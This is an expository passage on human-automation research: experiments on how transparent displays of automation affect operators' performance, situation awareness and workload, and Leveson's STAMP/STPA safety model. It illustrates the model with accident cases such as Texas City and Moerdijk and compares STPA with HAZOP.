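An ecological display mainly shows the process. To test whether it helps to show the automation's own activity as well, experimenters usually measure task performance, workload and situation awareness. The standard definition of situation awareness, quoted in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), is perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. Some researchers measure it by freezing a simulation and asking participants questions about its state. Others ask participants to rate their own awareness, which may measure confidence more than awareness. *Antecedents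 and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This makes situation awareness a useful measure, but a display that improves one of the two may not improve the other.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Each experiment compared a less transparent interface with a more transparent one. The first two used automatic devices that each handle a small part of the plant, such as controllers and protection systems. In the third, a program carried out the operating procedures for the whole plant. The details in the table come mainly from the review by van de Merwe and colleagues.

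| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Added information** | Automatic activity shown beside the components, detailed displays of controllers and programs, and spoken messages | Two separate displays of the program's current step, alerts, planned actions and history |
| **Performance** | Faster responses to upsets, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No gain in goals achieved; fewer deviations detected and fewer checks made |
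| **Situation awareness** | No change in experiment 1; better in experiment 2 when messages explained what had failed and why | No change |
| **Workload** | Lower | No change |

The evidence that the displays helped with small automatic devices is fairly persuasive, because the participants were professionals and the simulator was realistic. The results of experiment 3 are harder to interpret. The crews may have spent time on the new displays that they would otherwise have spent checking the plant, which would fit the drop in both checks and detections. The location of the information may also have mattered, since much of it was beside the components in the earlier experiments but on separate screens in the third. But the automation also changed, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the location.

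A presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes a 2009 experiment that appears to be the same one. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 percent power, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers looked for episodes in which operators had lost track of events, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. They identified 17 probable episodes and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. If the crews were already keeping up, a more transparent display had less room to improve their performance. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, any of which could have obscured a modest effect.

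### Reviews and a recent experiment

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021, including those of Skraaning and Jamieson. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, especially where people assessed proposals from automation or supervised it. Only two of the experiments found that it increased workload. However, twelve of the 17 used people who were not experts in the task, often students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Part of the difficulty is that "transparency" covers many different displays. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe examined work on the most widely used model of transparency and found that researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels of the model, sometimes within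 a single design.

A report's summary can be a poor guide to its results, as one of the most recent experiments shows. For *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator, each aviator simultaneously tracked a target, responded to warning lights, managed fuel and answered radio calls. Automation could take over any of these tasks when it estimated that the workload was too high. In the transparent sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. In the opaque sessions, the aviators saw only a switch for each task. In half the sessions of each kind, the aviator decided whether to accept a handover, and in the other half the automation imposed it.

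The summary states that transparency increased workload and impaired multitasking and monitoring, and it recommends opaque displays as the default. The averages in the report's table mostly show the opposite. The figures below are averages across the voluntary and forced sessions.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
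| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | No |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |

Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, but they then appear to have read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. The figures in the table indicate that transparency helped the aviators to multitask, monitor and anticipate, but made them somewhat worse at answering questions about the meaning of the current situation. That loss of comprehension matters, but it does not support a general preference for opaque displays. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust how the automation made its decisions, so some of the effects may come from the extra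 control. Ten minutes is too short to test Bainbridge's concerns about fading skills and long periods of watching.

Vogl and colleagues also suggest offering transparency on demand. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that this would add much. Greater transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to use automation, but letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it.

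Voluntary handovers in the Army experiment most clearly improved comprehension, which averaged 0.84 when aviators made the decision and 0.64 when the automation did. That would support Christoffersen and Woods's pairing of observability with directability, since people who direct the automation may understand it better. But one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had switched those tasks over themselves would remember them more easily. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handovers, perhaps because each decision took attention from other tasks.

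## Leveson's account of safety as control, 2004 to 2026

Experiments on displays usually involve one operator and one machine. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) applied the same concern with feedback to every controller of a hazardous system, including software, managers and regulators. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints through control and feedback.

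A safety constraint is a limit on what the system may do. One of Leveson's examples is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Water had to be flowing whenever catalyst entered, or the contents could overheat, but the program had no rule to open the water valve first. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss a flaw like this.

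### The four conditions for control

Leveson took four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who published them in 1956. A controller must have a goal, which in STAMP includes the safety constraints. It must also be able to affect the process (the action condition), contain a model of it (the model condition), and be able to ascertain its state (the observability condition). Unlike Kalman's definition, the observability condition applies to people and organisations as well as to equations.

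The process model contains the current state of the process, the ways that state can change and the required relationships between the variables. Feedback keeps the model's record of the current state up to date. If feedback is missing, late or false, the model diverges from the process, and the controller may choose an unsafe action. The same can happen if the controller misreads accurate feedback. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, one computer sent an error message and another treated it as flight data.

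In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds, and the table gives a case of each. Leveson describes the two airliner accidents. Her MIT colleague John Thomas describes the Mars case in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction* and the Learjet accident in another set of slides.

| Unsafe control action | Fault in the feedback | False process model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
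| A required action is missing | Bursting tyres damaged the landing gear sensors of a Learjet 60 during take-off | The aircraft was in flight | The computer refused the pilots' command for reverse thrust |
| An unsafe action is given | Nothing warned the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, that the radio beacon they had selected was not the nearest | "R" meant the beacon near Cali | The aircraft turned towards mountains |
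| An action comes too early, too late or out of order | Each pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore saw the status of only their own flight director, a guidance aid | The automatic throttle was maintaining the speed | The pilot flying noticed ten seconds before impact, too late to recover |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | Sensors on Mars Polar Lander's legs sent a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded | The craft had landed | The software shut down the descent engines above the surface |

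Some cases fit more than one row. For example, shutting down the lander's engines was also an unsafe command. The overlap matters little because the four kinds are mainly prompts to help an analyst think of what could go wrong.

### A robot with stabiliser legs

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. The analyst identifies the hazards, draws the control loops, lists the control actions that could be unsafe and works out how each could occur. Dulac and Leveson (2004) demonstrated an early version in *An Approach to Design for Safety in Complex Systems*, applying it to the design of a robot that would inspect and waterproof about 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. Workers who did this job handled a toxic chemical. Leveson's book develops the example.

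The robot's arm has to reach tiles 4 metres above the floor, but its base can be no more than 1.1 metres wide to fit through the doors. A base that narrow could tip sideways when the arm is out. A very heavy base would prevent this, but it would do more damage in a collision and be hard to push aside in an emergency. The designers therefore consider stabiliser legs, which extend before the arm does and retract before the robot drives off. The legs create a new problem, because the robot can now tip if the arm extends while they are not fully out.

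| Kind of unsafe action | How it could let the robot tip |
|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not extend the legs before the arm moves |
| Given when unsafe | It retracts the legs while the arm is out |
| Wrong time or order | It extends the arm before the legs are fully out |
| Stopped too soon | It stops extending the legs partway |

Each row becomes a constraint on the controller. One constraint is that the arm must stay in until the legs are out, so the controller needs feedback that they are out. The analyst then asks how the arm might extend at the wrong moment even with that rule in the software. The controller might command the legs to extend, wait the usual time and record them as extended even though one has jammed. A switch at the end of each leg's travel would detect the jam, but not a leg that is fully extended without touching the floor, so a careful designer might also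 measure the load on each foot.

A controller may restart with outdated values. Suppose it shuts down with the legs extended, and workers then retract them by hand to move the robot. If the controller restarts with its old values, it will still have the legs recorded as extended and may move the arm. Leveson's remedy is to set every such variable to "unknown" at startup and after any interruption, until a new reading arrives. The program also needs a rule for what to do in the meantime, in this case keeping the arm still, and a limit on how long it waits for the first reading.

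The "unknown" value also affects how engineers should word a constraint. For an interlock that protects people from a high-energy source behind a door, Leveson requires the power to be off whenever the door is not closed. If the rule only required the power to be off when the door is open, it would not cover the case where the controller has no reading of the door. Kalman's observer can start from a guess instead of "unknown", but this is safe only if the controller takes no hazardous action before the estimate settles.

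### Rules for feedback

Leveson based several of her design rules on accidents. One rule is that feedback should show the effect of a command, not just its arrival. In a US Air Force system, an operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and two lights indicated that it had opened. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the lights responded only to the signal. The valve had not opened, but the operator relied on the lights and left the backup valve closed, and the system exploded.

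Before the accident, an extensive quantitative analysis had concluded that the two valves were unlikely to fail together. Suppose each valve fails to open once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both valves fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if the lights always indicate success, the operator will never open the backup when the first valve sticks, and the system will fail once in 100 attempts. The analysis had left out the wiring error, which made the backup useless, because nobody could put a probability on it.

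People who supervise automation also need a source of information that does not pass through it. In June 1980, US command headquarters received warnings of a major nuclear attack, and the military prepared to retaliate. Officers contacted the warning sensors directly, learned that they had detected no missiles and cancelled the alert. The same thing happened three days later. The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that continually sent test messages to check the communication lines. These messages used the format of a real warning, with "000" for the number of missiles detected, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Engineers then changed the test messages so that they reported only on the communication system. Officers who had only the computer's display could not have checked the warnings, and Leveson warned in 2011 that organisations were removing many such direct links because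 they believed computer displays were enough.

The independent source must also keep working in an emergency. When an engine tore away from a DC-10's wing, it cut the lines that controlled the slats on the wing's leading edge and disabled the crew's warnings about the slats and an approaching stall.

A display should also make its own failure obvious. One nuclear plant replaced an analog alarm system with a digital one and skipped the safety analysis because the two did the same job. The old system's screens went blank when it failed, but the new system's screens froze, so the operators did not immediately realise that they had no working alarms. A launch control system that NASA was designing had a similar gap, because an operator could switch off the alarms without leaving any sign for the next shift.

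People are poor at noticing that something has not happened, and they can easily take silence as good news. Leveson recounts an incident in which an air traffic controller, just after a shift change, called an aircraft and got no reply. The controller assumed that it had already switched to the next sector's radio frequency. This seemed to be confirmed when the next sector did not call to ask where the aircraft was, and by the outgoing controller not having mentioned it. In fact the aircraft was out of contact with everyone. All three silences were as compatible with lost contact as with a routine handover, so they gave the controller little basis for telling the two apart.

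### Alarms and the cost of more information

Alarms draw attention to events operators might miss, but each one also takes up attention. Designers who want early warnings must set the limits close to normal operating values, which produces false alarms. After enough false alarms, people stop believing the real ones. Leveson advises designers to keep false alarms rare, mark urgent alarms clearly and show the order in which events occurred. An alarm should also identify its cause. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, had one message that could mean either too high or too low a dose. Operators could dismiss error messages and continue treatment five times by pressing a single key.

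Even a reliable alarm can make people less attentive. A US government report based on thousands of near accidents recommended disabling the altitude alert on all but a few long flights. Crews had come to rely on the sound, so they kept less track of their altitude and were more likely to overshoot it. Overshoots were rare in bad weather, when crews paid most attention.

Leveson warns that too much data can hide the few readings that matter, especially if an operator has to page through several screens to make one decision. But she also cites psychological research suggesting that people remember information better when they have to work out its meaning, so a display that takes no effort to read may not teach operators what they need to know when something unusual happens. The DURESS II results give some reason to doubt that this is a general problem, so this second warning probably applies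 more to displays that give the answer than to those that leave the diagnosis to the operator.

### Managers and regulators

In STAMP, organisations form a hierarchy of controllers. Each level sends constraints down, as laws, standards, budgets or procedures, and needs feedback on whether the level below is meeting them. A refinery manager, for example, needs to know the condition of the safety equipment, how well trained the staff are and whether they follow the safety rules. The chief executive needs less detail but has to cover more sites. Feedback at these levels can be very slow, and Leveson notes that a standard may take years to change while the technology continues to develop.

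In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson uses the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, to show how feedback can fail at several levels. Alarms and level sensors in the unit were out of order because managers had deferred maintenance, and the control board showed operators inaccurate information. The company also discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. Company audits did identify serious risks, but managers did not act on them, so better feedback alone would not have solved that part of the problem. Leveson describes managers who put short-term profit ahead of process safety, a failure of the goal condition more than of observability.

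The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, is a clearer case of missing feedback. During a restart, operators warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed, and the operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the restart was going too slowly and added heat. The protective devices worked as designed, but one of them closed the route by which gas could have escaped.

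Dutch regulators had mainly checked that the company had the right written procedures, with a few spot checks on whether staff used them. Like the command lamp, a written procedure records an instruction but not whether anyone carried it out. Leveson proposes instead listing the assumptions that a plant's safety depends on, such as that the catalyst is inert, and continuing to check whether they hold. She argues that leaks, which the process industry often uses to measure safety, would not have revealed the growing risk before the industry's major accidents of recent decades.

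### Comparisons with older methods

An accident that fits STAMP is weak evidence for it, because almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure to enforce some constraint. A better test is whether people who use STPA find dangers that people using other methods miss. The usual method in the process industry is HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team goes through the plant's diagrams and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow were higher or lower than intended, or reversed. STPA works from a diagram of control loops instead.

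Leveson considers the comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) the most scientific. It used the carbon dioxide removal system of a real fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation, and an STPA team later analysed it using only information from before that date. Both teams included people with over a decade of experience in their method, and neither team knew of the plant's later problems.

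| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Many experts on this kind of plant | Less than half the size, and less familiar with the system |
| **Time** | Full industry procedure with independent review | Less than half as long |
| **Output** | 436 recommended actions | Total not given; included critical recommendations that HAZOP had missed |
| **The later hydrogen fire** | Missed a contributing cause, the need to cut off a seal gas valve when one unit shut down | Anticipated the causes and the corrective actions |

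The result is impressive for a smaller team with less time, but the comparison used a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so on the fire STPA could do no worse than HAZOP. A fairer test would choose several plants before anyone knew how they would perform and also count what STPA missed.

Engineers from MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an uncrewed cargo spacecraft and found every cause that an earlier fault tree analysis had identified, plus others involving software and human error. Fault trees trace an accident back to combinations of failures, so they are likely to miss problems that involve no failure. Slides from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, refer to controlled studies in which the new approach found more causal scenarios.

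None of these results shows that STPA reduces accidents. A longer list of causes helps only if the additions are real and someone acts on them. Direct evidence would be hard to get because major accidents are rare. If plants of some type have one major accident per thousand years of operation and STPA halves that rate, 5,000 plant-years would produce about five accidents without STPA and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leveson acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that evaluation in the process industry is only beginning.

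The 2026 paper also says, briefly and without an example, that AI in process control will worsen the problems of operators who supervise automation, whose work can no longer be reduced to a fixed procedure.

### Effort and precision

One fair criticism of STPA is that it takes a lot of work. Thomas devised a procedure in which the analyst considers each command under every combination of the relevant conditions. If the robot's legs can be extended, retracted, partway or unknown, its arm stowed, extended or unknown, and its base moving, still or unknown, there are 36 combinations for each command. Ten variables with three values each would give 59,049, so a large system needs software or some way of grouping the cases.

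Leveson replies that other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once people have training and experience, and the fertiliser study supports this. But she says that many published comparisons with HAZOP are unfair because inexperienced teams performed STPA badly. This seems to conflict with the claim in the preface to her 2011 book that the new approach is easier to use than existing techniques. STPA may be hard to learn but save time for experts.

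STPA is also a qualitative method. Thomas wrote in a report for Sandia National Laboratories that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. The report then supplied a mathematical structure. Researchers at the University of Virginia proposed another formal version in *FSTPA-I*. Thomas's structure makes the search for unsafe commands more systematic, but it is not an equivalent of Kalman's rank test.

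The lack of such a test is a limitation. For the two tanks, STPA would lead an analyst to ask how the operator learns the level of tank 1. It would not show that a gauge on tank 2 is enough, or how large the error would be if the operator had only a tenth of a unit of time. But no rank test could have revealed that a screen might freeze or that managers would ignore an audit, because neither appears in the equations. Engineers who have a good model of the physical process can use STPA to identify which quantities the controller needs, and control theory to check whether the instruments can supply them accurately and in time.
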